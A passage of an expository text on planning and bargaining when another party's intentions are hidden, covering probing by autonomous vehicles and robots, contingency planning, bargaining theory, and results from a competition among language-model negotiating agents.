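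Low confidence also makes a planner needlessly cautious when the other driver is predictable. Fisac and colleagues found that their car overtook the other driver with the confidence parameter at 1 but stayed behind when the parameter was below 0.3. At the crossing, a planner that uses the fixed forecast of 0.5 when it has low confidence in the response model will stop once that confidence drops below one-third. If the model was right, stopping wastes 2 seconds on average.

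A stricter rule is to take a step only if the agent will still have a safe manoeuvre when the other party doesn't react. A car creeping at 5 km/h needs about 0.8 metres to stop by the formula Camara and Fox use, so it can creep until it is that close to the pedestrian's path. A car changing lanes may put a wheel over the line as long as the space it came from stays open. The rule forbids going at the crossing, whatever the response model predicts. If the 0.3% figure was correct, the rule adds a delay of 1 second per encounter. The delay is longer in dense traffic, where some drivers make room only for a car that can no longer turn back.

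Designers also have to decide which actions by others the fallback must be safe against. No manoeuvre is safe against a driver who might swerve in any direction at any moment, so a planner required to find one would freeze like Trautman's robot.

A *chance constraint* instead caps the estimated probability of trouble:

P(the vehicles stay a safe distance apart throughout the plan) ≥ 1 − ε

Tian and colleagues build such a limit into their search, and He and colleagues set ε at 2%. The table shows how often the car went first in He and colleagues' runs, for different estimates of how open the driver was to persuasion. The driver would in fact always have changed her role to fit the car's.

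| Planner's estimate of p | Driver starts as leader | Driver starts as follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 87.8% | 96.4% |
| 0.98 | 78.9% | 96.4% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 38.9% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 1.2% |

He and colleagues link the sudden drop to the 2% limit. At an estimate of 0.98, the chance that she won't change is just within the limit, but at 0.95 the chance is 5%, which rules out persuasion. A small amount of unwarranted doubt therefore removed nearly all of the car's advantage.

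A limit of 2% is also loose by the standards of real traffic. The rule counts any approach within 7.5 metres as a violation, so a violation need not be a crash. But if the same limit applied to actual collisions at the crossing, it would permit going even at the original estimate of 2%, or one pedestrian in fifty. A limit of 0.1% would forbid going at an estimate of 0.3% but allow it at 0.05%. The estimate, however, comes from the same response model that may have left out the pedestrian who isn't looking.

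## Acting to find out what someone intends

A response model may not cover a pedestrian who isn't looking, and a car approaching her can't collect better recordings, but it can still try to find out more about her. An agent can *watch*, updating its belief from what the other person does anyway. It can *ask* a question in words. It can also *probe*, which means choosing an action partly because the other person's reaction will reveal their type. For example, a driver might drift towards the next lane to see whether the car there makes room.

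Watching requires no extra action, but it helps only if counterparts with different intentions already behave differently. Asking can reveal an intention in seconds, but drivers at motorway speed can't hold a conversation, and some counterparts have reasons not to answer truthfully. Probing needs no words, but it imposes on strangers who never agreed to be tested.

### Measuring what a probe teaches

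The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) × log₂ b(θ)

Here b(θ) is the probability that the agent assigns to type θ, and the sum runs over all types. Entropy is 1 bit when there are two equally likely types and 0 when the agent is certain of the type. The agent learns more from actions that lower entropy more on average.

Suppose half of pedestrians at the unmarked crossing are deferring and half are determined. The numbers are again invented, with losses measured in seconds.

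| | Deferring | Determined |
|---|---|---|
| Chance she steps out if the car stops | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chance she steps out if the car creeps | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Expected cost of stopping | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Expected cost of creeping | 2.2 | 5.8 |

The chances average out to the 0.5 and 0.2 of the original example, so stopping still costs 6 seconds on average and creeping 4.

If the car creeps and she waits, Bayes' rule gives weights of 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49 for deferring and 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31 for determined, so the chance that she is deferring rises to 61%. If she steps out, the weights are 0.01 and 0.19, and the chance that she is determined rises to 95%. She waits 80% of the time, which leaves 0.96 bits of entropy, and steps out 20% of the time, which leaves 0.29. The weighted average is 0.83 bits, down from 1, so creeping yields about 0.17 bits of information. Stopping yields only about 0.03, because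 neither reaction moves the belief beyond 60 to 40.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a planner that seeks such reactions. At each step it maximises the expected value of

H(belief now) − H(belief after the reaction) + λ × task reward

The first two terms reward the car for learning. The task reward covers the car's ordinary aims, above all avoiding collisions, and λ sets its weight. The planner predicts each type's reaction using the same leader-follower model as the cars that merged ahead of people to slow them down.

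Creeping does better on both time and information at this crossing, so the choice of λ doesn't matter. But the number of bits the car gains doesn't measure how much time they save. If the car knew every pedestrian's type, it would creep past the deferring ones and stop for the determined ones, losing an average of 3.9 seconds instead of 4. That knowledge would save only a tenth of a second, but a planner with an information bonus would give up time to get it regardless of how little it saves.

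### One action that both makes progress and teaches

*Dual control*, a theory that the Soviet engineer A. A. Feldbaum published in 1960, values learning only by what it saves later. Write x for the positions and speeds of everyone involved, and b for the agent's belief. The lowest cost the agent can expect from here on is

V(x, b) = the minimum, over actions u, of [cost of u now + expected V(x′, b′)]

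where x′ and b′ are the situation and the belief after the counterpart has reacted. Because b′ depends on u, a revealing action can lower future costs even if it is more expensive now. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that an agent following this rule probes only to the extent that probing improves its expected performance.

Suppose that creeping loses 23 seconds instead of 12 when a pedestrian steps out in front of the car. Creeping now loses 6.2 seconds on average and stopping still loses 6, so a car that will never see her again should stop. If the car will meet the same pedestrian at the same crossing tomorrow, it should creep today. It can then creep again if she waited and stop if she stepped out, for an expected total loss of 11.61 seconds over the two days. If it stops today, it learns less and the expected total is 11.68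 seconds, only 0.07 more. With the information bonus, the car would creep even if it will never meet her again, as long as λ is below about 0.7 bits per second.

Only the simplest problems can be solved exactly, because the planner has to consider every action, every reaction to it, the belief that follows, the best action given that belief, and so on. With five actions and five reactions per step, six steps produce about 244 million sequences, and real steering and braking vary continuously. Sadigh and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a bonus for information, an approach that Hu and Fisac call *explicit* dual control. Hu and Fisac's own *implicit* version approximates V directly. It samples a few possible types and reactions, lets the plan branch on them for the first steps, and assumes that the agent learns nothing more after that.

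### Probing drivers

Sadigh and colleagues tested their planner with eight people aged 21 to 26 in a driving simulator. Each person drove attentively in some runs and played a game on a phone while driving in others. The automated car either estimated the driver's attention passively or probed it by nudging into the driver's lane, braking in front of the driver, or inching into an intersection. An attentive driver should react to each of these moves, but a distracted one may not.

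Across all runs, the car assigned an average probability of 0.66 to the driver being attentive when she was attentive, and 0.34 when she was distracted. The probing car's estimates were more accurate than the passive car's in both cases. It also adjusted its probes as it learned. When the driver was distracted, it returned to its own lane, braked less hard or backed out of the intersection to give her room.

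The study had only eight drivers, and its design made the problem easier than it is on a road, because the car had to distinguish only two types of driver and the researchers had instructed each person to be one or the other. Sadigh and colleagues also cautioned that estimating someone's state isn't the end goal. In a journal article two years later, Sadigh and colleagues report that probing also improved efficiency.

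Hu and Fisac compared planners on a simulated highway, where a car had to overtake a driver without knowing which lane she preferred or how distracted she was. They ran 100 trials for each setting of each planner. The two planners that probed the driver's intentions offered better combinations of safety and performance than the three that didn't. Of those two, the implicit planner consistently outperformed the explicit one. In one trial, the implicit planner overtook in 6 seconds, while a planner that relied on passive observation was still behind the same driver after 10 seconds because it never detected that she was willing to make room.

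The implicit planner is not yet ready for traffic. Its collision rate stayed below 15% at its least cautious setting, but that would still be intolerable on a real road. Each plan also took an average of 0.48 seconds to compute, longer than the simulation's 0.2-second time step, and about 4 seconds with three people nearby.

A later version adds a *shield*, a program that takes over with a safe manoeuvre when a collision is imminent. Hu, Isele and colleagues (2023) tested it on one-tenth-scale cars in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning*. They programmed the car in front to make way only once the other came close, so a car that kept its distance would never see it give way. A planner that had a shield but didn't probe was too cautious to overtake. A planner that probed without allowing for its shield overtook aggressively and set off emergency manoeuvres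 in near misses. The version that probed while planning to avoid such emergencies overtook more smoothly.

### Steering someone towards a revealing choice

A probe need not be a nudge. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for *critical decision points*, situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. For a situation s, they compute

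M(s) = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ)

where πᵢ gives the probabilities of the person's next action if she has goal i, D measures how far two such sets of probabilities differ, and the sum runs over all pairs of goals. A situation counts as a critical decision point if M exceeds a threshold. The robot looks several moves ahead and picks the action that best combines progress on the task with bringing such a point closer.

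In their cooking task, a person and a robot take turns working on one of 30 dishes, and only the person knows which. Suppose the vegetables on the counter would suit either a salad or a stew. If the robot puts something in the pan, it may spoil the salad, so it fetches the last ingredient that both dishes need. The person then shows which dish she is making by putting the kale in the bowl or in the pan.

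A dish took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake. In simulation, the pair needed 0.70 extra steps with this method. They needed 7.02 extra steps when the robot maximised information gain, and 11.0 when it watched, updated its belief and helped with the dish that seemed most likely. A version that ignored the history of the person's actions needed 9.46 extra steps. Maximising information gain did badly because the robot often committed to ingredients that the dish didn't need.

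The simulated cooks never made mistakes, and Ghose and colleagues had trained the robot's goal predictor on sequences from the same 30 recipes. They also adapted the competing methods to the kitchen themselves. They tested a real robot on two dishes, with one of the researchers as the cook. The robot and cook took one extra step on one dish and three on the other, compared with seven to ten with the other methods.

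The same idea works against an opponent. In hide-and-seek, a robot seeker knew six to eight routes that the hider might be following, but not which one. The hider dodged whenever it saw the seeker, which revealed little about its route. So the seeker showed itself just long enough to drive the hider towards a junction where the routes split, then moved out of view and watched which way the hider went. In a real room, with a researcher steering the hider, the seeker took 27 time steps on average to catch it, 24 fewer than chasing the hider on sight and 39 fewer than searching at random.

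### Keeping both options open

Some people reveal their intentions soon enough without a probe. *Contingency planning* prepares for this by choosing a first stretch of the plan that suits every type, followed by a separate continuation for each. Peters and colleagues write the problem as

minimise Σ b(θ) × cost of the plan for type θ

subject to two conditions. Every plan must be safe for its own type, and all the plans must be identical until a *branching time*, when the agent expects to know the type.

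Their example is a pedestrian in the middle of the road who has been walking right but has just looked back to the left. If the car plans only for the more likely direction, it may hit her. If it plans as though her direction will never become clear, it treats both sides of the road as blocked and brakes hard. A contingency planner estimates that her direction will be clear within about a second, so it slows the car just enough to be able to pass on either side.

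In simulations of this scene and of overtaking on a highway, planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often than the others, which all failed in less than 1% of runs. Contingency planning was also more efficient than planning as if the uncertainty would last. It did even better when Peters and colleagues gave it the true branching time, which no real car could have.

People may reveal their intentions at different times. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) gives each person a separate branching time. In simulations of a robot that had to pass two people, one behind the other, in 100 set-ups, success rose from 66% with a single branching time to 94% with several. However, the older method succeeded in four set-ups where the new one failed. In some of the failures, the robot froze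 because it had not allowed for the second person early enough, slowed down too much and ran out of safe ways past.

Contingency planning is better than probing when the other party will soon reveal their type anyway and the agent loses little by following a single plan for all types until then. It also avoids nudging the other party. But the method of Peters and colleagues treats the branching time, when the plan splits by type, as fixed, so it doesn't account for any benefit of learning the type sooner. The scale-model car made way only for a car close behind it, so a planner that waited for it to reveal its type might wait forever. Probing makes sense in that case, provided the agent can safely withdraw.

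### Asking in words

A question also has a price, because it interrupts someone. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, built a drone for search and rescue that asks its operator a question only if the answer could change its route. It chooses the set of questions U that minimises

fixed cost of interrupting + cost per item × number of items in U + expected cost of any further questions

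and stops asking once every remaining possibility leads to the same route. In their simulations an interruption cost 10 and each item 1.

As in dual control, an answer has value only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose the drone's shortest route passes a fire, which it has a 5% chance of being able to cross, and a net, which it has a 50% chance of being able to cross. If either is impassable, the drone must take a detour. Each separate question carries a penalty of 11, while asking about both obstacles at once carries a penalty of 12. Asking about the net first has an expected penalty of 16.5, because half the time a second question follows. Asking about the fire first has an expected penalty of only 11.55, because the fire nearly always blocks the way, and then the net doesn't matter.

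Fang and colleagues gave a real drone three spoken commands, such as fetching medicine "from the box" when there were several boxes. The drone succeeded with only one command when it never asked questions. It succeeded with all three when it asked about every uncertainty, which took 2.7 questions on average, and when it asked selectively, which took 1.3. These success rates come from a single flight per command, but a larger set of simulations gave similar results. Never asking worked in 71% of simple cases and 40% of complex ones, while both ways of asking always worked.

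The operator in these tests is the drone's principal and wants it to understand, but even a willing partner can tire of questions. Ghose and colleagues give the example of someone who says "I want oatmeal for breakfast" without saying whether to use milk or water, which toppings to add or what order to do things in. A robot that asked about each would be more trouble than help. It could instead use that request to narrow down the possible goals and learn the rest from what the person does.

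Fang and colleagues built a second mode for shared tasks, in which the drone estimates which task a person will do next, based on how close she is to each one and which way she is heading, without asking her. It joins her if the task needs two and otherwise does something else. Physical trials took 20.6 seconds on average, compared with 27.6 when the drone went to the nearest unfinished task. The system can't yet switch to asking her when it becomes unsure.

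### When the reaction misleads

Probing works only while different types of people react differently, and they may stop doing so once they recognise a probe. Suppose half of the deferring pedestrians learn that a creeping car is only testing them and will stop if they step out, so they behave like determined ones. The chance that a deferring pedestrian steps out then rises from 0.02 to 0.2. A pedestrian who steps out is now determined with a probability of 66%, but a car still using the old figures would put it at 95%. Creeping yields 0.03 bits of information, no more than stopping did. The hide-and-seek robot avoided this problem by watching when the hider couldn't see it, which a car on an open road can't do.

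A probe can also create the intention it seems to reveal. A driver who would have made room may take offence at a car nudging into her lane and close the gap. The car then records her as aggressive, although the car made her so a second earlier. The planner of Sadigh and colleagues treats her driving style as fixed, so it can't represent this change, though they acknowledge that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when probed. Hu and Fisac let hidden traits change over time but leave the robot's effect on those traits to future work. The car can partly check for this effect by withdrawing and continuing to watch. A driver who was merely provoked may relax, while a determined one will probably keep closing gaps. Smaller probes also give less offence but reveal less.

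The list of types may also omit the true one. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the types on the list, so the agent can become nearly certain of a wrong answer. Suppose a tenth of pedestrians haven't noticed the car and step out half the time whatever it does, and the rest are split evenly between deferring and determined. If someone steps out in front of the creeping car, there is a 22% chance that she is unaware. A car with only the two original types on its list gives that possibility no probability and is 95% sure that she is determined. This matters because a determined pedestrian is probably watching the car and may jump back, but an unaware one won't.

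All of these planners depend on such a list. Peters and colleagues assume a fixed set of intentions, and Ghose and colleagues assume a known set of goals that people pursue without mistakes or changes of mind. If a person's actual intention isn't on the list, further probing won't help. An agent can watch for behaviour that every listed type makes unlikely, reserve some probability for an unlisted type, and keep a safe fallback.

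## Bargaining when the other side's limits are hidden

In a negotiation, the most important part of a counterpart's type is usually the reservation value, the worst terms they would accept. Holding firm wins better terms from a counterpart who can still concede, but it leads to an impasse with one who is already at their limit.

### One final offer

Suppose a seller owns something that is of no use to him and can name a single price, which the buyer must take or leave. Her value for it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and she buys if the price is no higher than that. At a price of p she buys with probability (100 − p)/100, so the seller earns on average

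p × (100 − p)/100

The seller's best price is 50, at which he sells half the time and earns 25 on average. The other half of the deals fail, although nearly all of those buyers would have paid something. The failed deals are the less valuable ones, so they account for only a quarter of the possible gains.

Small departures from the seller's best price of 50 hardly affect him, but they matter to buyers. He earns 25 at that price and 24 at either 40 or 60. Buyers gain 18 on average at a price of 40, 12.5 at 50 and 8 at 60.

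The calculation assumes that the offer is final. If the buyer refuses to pay 50, the seller learns that her value is below 50 and would like to try 25. A buyer who expects this may refuse 50 even if the item is worth more than that to her. In *Lecture 12*, Wolitzky (2024) solves the case where the seller can keep making offers. If each round of delay takes 10% off the value of a deal, then in the simplest equilibrium he opens at about 24. Only buyers with values above 76 accept, and he then drops to 18 and keeps lowering the price. His average earnings fall to 12, less than half of what the final offer earned, so a bargainer can gain from being unable to back down, as in chicken. In this equilibrium, his opening price approaches zero as the time between offers shrinks, a result known as the Coase conjecture. In other equilibria he lowers the price only slowly, because buyers would take a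 faster cut as a sign that much lower prices were coming soon.

The seller can also hold his price if buyers have an alternative to buying from him. Suppose some buyers refuse his first price and stay. He will never charge less than the lowest value any of them places on the good, so the buyer with that value gains nothing by staying and should have taken her alternative. The same reasoning then applies to the buyer with the next-lowest value, and so on, until no buyers remain who would give him a reason to cut the price.

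### Two hidden limits

Usually the seller's limit is hidden too. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses this case. The buyer and the seller each submit a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's bid is at least the seller's asking price, they trade at the average of the two; otherwise there is no deal. Suppose the seller's value s and the buyer's value b are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

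Honest offers would produce every worthwhile deal, but honesty isn't an equilibrium. Suppose sellers ask for exactly what the object is worth to them. A buyer who values it at 0.6 and bids 0.6 trades 60% of the time and gains 0.09 on average. If she bids 0.4, she trades less often but pays less when she does, and her average gain rises to 0.12. Sellers have the same incentive to ask for more than the object is worth to them.

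The game has an equilibrium in which both sides follow straight-line rules:

seller's ask = 2/3 × s + 1/4

buyer's bid = 2/3 × b + 1/12

To check the buyer's rule, suppose sellers follow theirs, so that asking prices are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. A bid of B within that range succeeds with probability 3/2 × (B − 1/4). The asks it beats average halfway between 1/4 and B, which makes the average price 3/4 × B + 1/16. Her expected gain is therefore

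3/2 × (B − 1/4) × (b − 3/4 × B − 1/16)

Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives B = 2/3 × b + 1/12, which is the rule above. The same calculation confirms the seller's rule.

The bid reaches the asking price only when the buyer's value b exceeds the seller's value s by at least 1/4. If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks about 0.52, the buyer bids about 0.48, and they miss a trade that would have gained them a combined 0.2. The table compares this equilibrium with trading whenever the buyer's value is higher, and with a fixed price of 0.5 that each side can only accept or refuse.

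| | Every worthwhile deal | Straight-line equilibrium | Fixed price of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs that trade | 50% | 28% | 25% |
| Average gain per pair | 1/6, or 0.167 | 9/64, or 0.141 | 1/8, or 0.125 |

Bluffing prevents 44% of the worthwhile deals but loses only 16% of the gains, because the lost deals are those with the smallest gains. The fixed price does somewhat worse, but it gives nobody a reason to bluff. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that a fixed price can lose at most half of the possible gains when the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value.

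### Why no protocol recovers every deal

More rounds of offers, a different pricing rule or a mediator might seem likely to save the missing deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can save all of them under these conditions:

- One buyer and one seller bargain over a single indivisible object.
- Each knows their own value and treats the other's as an independent draw from a range in which every value is possible.
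- The two ranges overlap.
- Both are neutral about risk, and an extra unit of money is worth the same to them whether or not they trade.
- Either can stay out if they expect to lose by taking part, and no outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the two trade exactly when the buyer values the object more.

The proof first reduces all bargaining procedures to one kind. Suppose a go-between privately asks each side for its value, then bargains exactly as that side would have. Neither side can gain by lying to the go-between, because if it could, it could also have gained by bargaining differently itself. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to consider procedures in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

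However, buyers and sellers need a reason to be honest. A buyer with a value of 0.6 could claim that it is 0.59. She would then trade as often and on the same terms as a buyer whose value is 0.59, and gain 0.01 more from each trade. To keep her honest, the procedure must leave her better off than the 0.59 buyer by at least 0.01 times that buyer's chance of trading. The same holds at every step down to zero. If every worthwhile deal happens, a buyer with value b trades with probability b. Adding up the steps then gives her an expected gain of at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. Sellers need another 1/6, but trade creates gains of only 1/6 in total, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

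Giving up the small deals reduces how much each side must gain to be honest about its value. If the two sides trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, each needs to gain 9/128 on average. The total, 9/64, equals the average gain from those trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure can achieve larger expected gains in this uniform case, so the simple sealed-offer game does as well as any.

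The theorem holds only under certain conditions. If sellers' values all lie below 40 and buyers' all lie above 60, a fixed price of 50 produces every deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another exception, in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile deal. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2014) found that efficient trade can be possible when people's willingness to pay rises with their wealth. A later version of the paper lists several proofs that the loss fades as the number of buyers and sellers grows. The theorem doesn't apply to the final-offer example either, since everybody knows the seller's value there. A price of zero would have saved every deal, but the seller had no reason to choose it.

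### Waiting as a signal

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model has no hidden information. Two people take turns proposing how to divide 100 until one accepts, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by δ. Suppose whoever proposes keeps x. The responder could refuse, propose next and keep x herself a round later, which is worth δx now. The proposer therefore has to offer her δx, so x = 100 − δx, which gives x = 100/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, the split is about 53 to 47. If the proposer's δ is 0.9 but the responder's is only 0.8, the proposer keeps about 71.

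In this model, more patient bargainers get better terms, but the side that receives the first offer always accepts it. Both sides can work out what refusing would bring, so a threat to hold out for more isn't credible. Wolitzky describes incomplete information as a leading explanation for delays in actual bargaining.

A seller's willingness to wait can be more convincing than his claim that his limit is high, because any seller can make that claim but only one with little to gain from the current offer finds the delay worthwhile. Suppose a buyer offers 60, and a seller believes that holding out would raise the price to 70 but reduce his gain by 20%. If the object is worth 10 to him, he gains 50 by accepting now and the equivalent of 48 by waiting, so he accepts. If it is worth 50 to him, he gains 10 by accepting now and the equivalent of 16 by waiting, so he waits.

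In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, both sides signal this way. They eventually make every worthwhile deal, so they lose time rather than trades. Admati and Perry, in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, found equilibria in which the delay remains even when the parties could reply almost at once, because a delay is a convincing signal only if waiting hurts the party who delays.

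*The Effects of Delay in Bargaining* (Fong) uses data from millions of eBay negotiations. The longer a buyer delayed, the more likely the seller was to accept her offer, but the longer a seller delayed, the more likely the negotiation was to fail. These effects appeared even with delays of under six hours.

### Pretending to be stubborn

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) replaced uncertainty about values with uncertainty about stubbornness. In an invented example, two business partners have to divide 100. Each has a 5% chance of being stubborn, which means demanding 60 and never accepting less. Otherwise, a partner is flexible but can pretend to be stubborn. If both demand 60, a *war of attrition* begins, in which each hopes the other will give in first.

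A flexible partner might propose 50 each, but this would reveal that she is flexible while she still fears that he is stubborn. Abreu and Gul proved that when the parties can make offers frequently, whoever reveals flexibility first gets about as little as she would by conceding. So each flexible partner's only real choice is when to give in and take 40.

Suppose each day of delay takes 1% off the value of a deal. A partner who could get 40 now by giving in loses 0.4 by waiting a day. If the other partner gives in that day, she gets 60 instead, a gain of 20. Waiting breaks even when the chance that he gives in is 0.4/20, or 2% a day. If the chance were higher, she would wait, and if it were lower, she would give in at once. In equilibrium, each partner therefore gives in at a rate of 2% a day, at a moment the other can't predict.

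Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, give the general formula. If i and j demand shares αᵢ and αⱼ, and delay costs i a fraction rᵢ of a deal's value per day, then j gives in at the rate

λⱼ = rᵢ × (1 − αⱼ) / (αᵢ + αⱼ − 1)

Only flexible partners give in, so the longer a partner holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. After t days without agreement, each side believes that the other is stubborn with probability 0.05 × exp(0.02t). That is 9% after 30 days, 37% after 100 and 100% after 150. By then every flexible partner has given in. If both are stubborn, which happens once in 400 negotiations, they never agree.

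Half of these negotiations end within about 17 days, but waiting substantially reduces what flexible partners gain. A flexible partner is always indifferent between waiting and giving in, so negotiating is worth no more to her than the 40 she could have taken on the first day. Two flexible partners who could prove they were flexible would get 50 each.

Now suppose that one partner loses 2% a day to delay, while the other still loses 1%. The impatient partner will wait only if she thinks the patient one has a 4% chance of giving in each day. Each day he holds out is then stronger evidence of stubbornness than each day she does, so she would become certain that he is stubborn after 75 days, while he would need 150 days to become certain about her. These dates can't differ in equilibrium. Once she was certain, she would give in, so he would stop conceding shortly before that day, and she would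 then have no reason to wait for it. In equilibrium, she therefore gives in at the start with a probability of 78%. If she doesn't, he considers her more likely to be stubborn, and both become certain on the same day.

The patient partner's advantage grows as stubbornness becomes rarer. If only one person in a thousand is stubborn, the impatient partner gives in at once 97% of the time. Demanding less also strengthens a bargainer's position, because the other side loses more each day by refusing a better offer. Abreu and Gul showed that when stubbornness is very rare and a stubborn bargainer could be insisting on any of many different demands, the parties agree almost immediately, and each party's share is inversely proportional to the rate at which it loses value from delay. Here the patient partner would get about 67, the same as in Rubinstein's model with very frequent offers.

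A good alternative can remove the reason to pretend to be stubborn. Suppose each partner could leave and get 45 elsewhere. A partner who was convinced the other was stubborn would leave rather than accept 40, so pretending would gain nothing. Fanning and Wolitzky report that Compte and Jehiel proved this in 2002, and that in their model the parties immediately agree on the split they would choose if nobody could be stubborn. The result holds only when the alternative is better than a stubborn counterpart's offer, so it matters less when stubborn people make moderate demands.

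### How people bargain

*The Sealed Bid Mechanism* describes eight laboratory experiments in which people playing the sealed-offer game captured a large portion of the possible gains. The game has many equilibria, but their offers broadly resembled the straight-line one.

Some real markets lose more than hidden information requires. Larsen (2014), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied dealers haggling over used cars after wholesale auctions. Between 17% and 24% of pairs failed to trade although both could have gained, wasting 12% to 23% of the available gains. The uniform example's loss of 16% falls within that range, but this doesn't confirm the theory, because Larsen estimated that the best outcome the theorem allows in this market is close to full efficiency. Most of the loss must therefore have other causes. The published version, Larsen (2021), used about 265,000 bargaining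 sequences.

One cause may be how people conduct the talks. Larsen, Lu and Zhang, in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, analysed tens of thousands of used-car negotiations that employees of a third company mediated by phone. High-performing mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than low-performing ones. They did so by helping the parties agree faster, not by urging them to keep negotiating.

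The evidence on wars of attrition is mixed. In an experiment by Embrey and colleagues that Fanning and Wolitzky describe, some people unknowingly bargained with a computer that never changed its demand. People made the same demand more often when such computers were among the possible opponents, so they apparently saw the benefit of imitating a stubborn bargainer. But many still asked for an equal split, and agreement took longer than the model predicts. When Heggedal and colleagues added outside options, people imitated the computers less but walked away too often, so bargaining became no more efficient. Wolitzky cites research on real strikes, which finds that they are more common and longer when there is more private information, as theory predicts. But it also finds that one side rarely gives in completely, so there is more compromise than the war of attrition allows.

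Fairness may explain some of this compromise. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. People often refuse small shares, even though accepting would make them better off. Suppose the buyers in the final-offer example refuse to pay more than two-thirds of what the object is worth to them. A seller who still asks 50 now sells to only a quarter of them and earns 12.5. His best price is about 33, at which he again sells to half and earns about 17, so fairness lowers the price here without increasing the number of sales.

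A shared idea of fairness can help bargainers avoid the impasse that competing ideas can cause. In an experiment by Roth and Malouf (1979), pairs bargained over how to divide the chances of winning, and each person had their own prize. When the two prizes were worth the same, pairs always split the chances equally. When one prize was worth three times as much as the other, some pairs agreed on equal chances, others gave the person with the smaller prize a 75% chance, which made the expected winnings equal, and some never agreed.

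Conversation can also change each side's values, which the models treat as fixed. A buyer may raise her limit when she learns that a car has a new engine, or lower it if she feels insulted. People also care about future dealings. A landlord may refuse one tenant's reasonable request because other tenants would hear of it, while two firms that trade every month have reason not to press each other too hard. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) found that both communication and repeated interaction reduced conflict in a laboratory bargaining game. The game was about a shift in power between the two sides, so it is only indirect evidence about hidden limits.

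Negotiating over several issues can increase the total value the two sides get. Suppose a landlord and a tenant negotiate over the rent and the moving date. Getting his way on the rent is worth 80 points to the landlord, and getting his way on the date is worth 20. The numbers are reversed for the tenant. If they split both differences evenly, each gets 50 points, but if each gives way on the issue they care less about, both get 80.

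Priorities can be hidden too, and the tenant may pretend to care about the rent so that she can demand something in return for giving way on it. The landlord can probe by offering two packages that are equally good for him, such as a lower rent with a later date or a higher rent with an earlier one, and seeing which she prefers. Fanning and Wolitzky cite a 2019 result by Peski for cases where only one side's priorities are hidden and either side might be stubborn. The side whose priorities are known can then secure half of the total by letting its counterpart choose from a menu of every package that would give it that much.

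## What happens when language models negotiate

Companies such as Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). An agent built on a language model writes its offers in ordinary language, normally without first calculating an equilibrium. Its training and its principal's instructions shape how it bargains. In recent trials, some of these agents conceded too much, some held out until the talks failed, and some missed what the counterpart had just revealed about its limit.

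### The MIT competition

Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues organised the largest competition of this kind. Over two rounds, 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and the organisers ran 180,098 negotiations between the agents. In the first round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the second, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. The contracts covered several issues, so each side could concede on the issues that mattered less to it. Every agent met every other agent twice in each scenario, once in each role.

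All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Each was told to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take its whole approach from the participant's instructions. The competition therefore shows how instructions change the results of one small model, but it is weak evidence of how current models bargain without instructions on how to negotiate.

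The organisers had a larger model, GPT-4.5, rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on two traits. *Warmth* means being friendly and showing understanding of the other side's needs. *Dominance* means being firm and pressing one's own interests. An agent can score high on both. One of the organisers also rated a fifth of the instructions by hand and largely agreed with the model, with correlations of 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance.

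The table gives the organisers' estimates of how an agent's average result changes with 50 more points of either trait. Furniture results are in dollars, and contract results are in points. "Unclear" means the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| | Talks ending in a deal | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
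| Table | 75% | +$6 | −$6 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chair | 68% | +$3 | Unclear | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment contract | 69% | +112 | −33 | Unclear | +28 |
| Rental contract | 63% | +226 | −90 | Unclear | Unclear |

Warm agents did better overall in all four scenarios. In the rental talks, 50 more points of warmth was associated with a gain of about 12% over the average result. But among talks that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less in three scenarios, and dominant agents earned more in two.

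Warm agents did better because they reached more deals. In the rental talks, 50 more points of warmth raised the odds of a deal by roughly 65%, which would lift a success rate of 63% to about 74%. The two parties' combined points also rose with warmth in both contract scenarios, mainly because warm agents failed to reach a deal less often. Among completed deals, warmth made no clear difference to the combined total, so the results don't clearly show that warm agents were better at finding trades that helped both sides.

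### Earning more per deal and less overall

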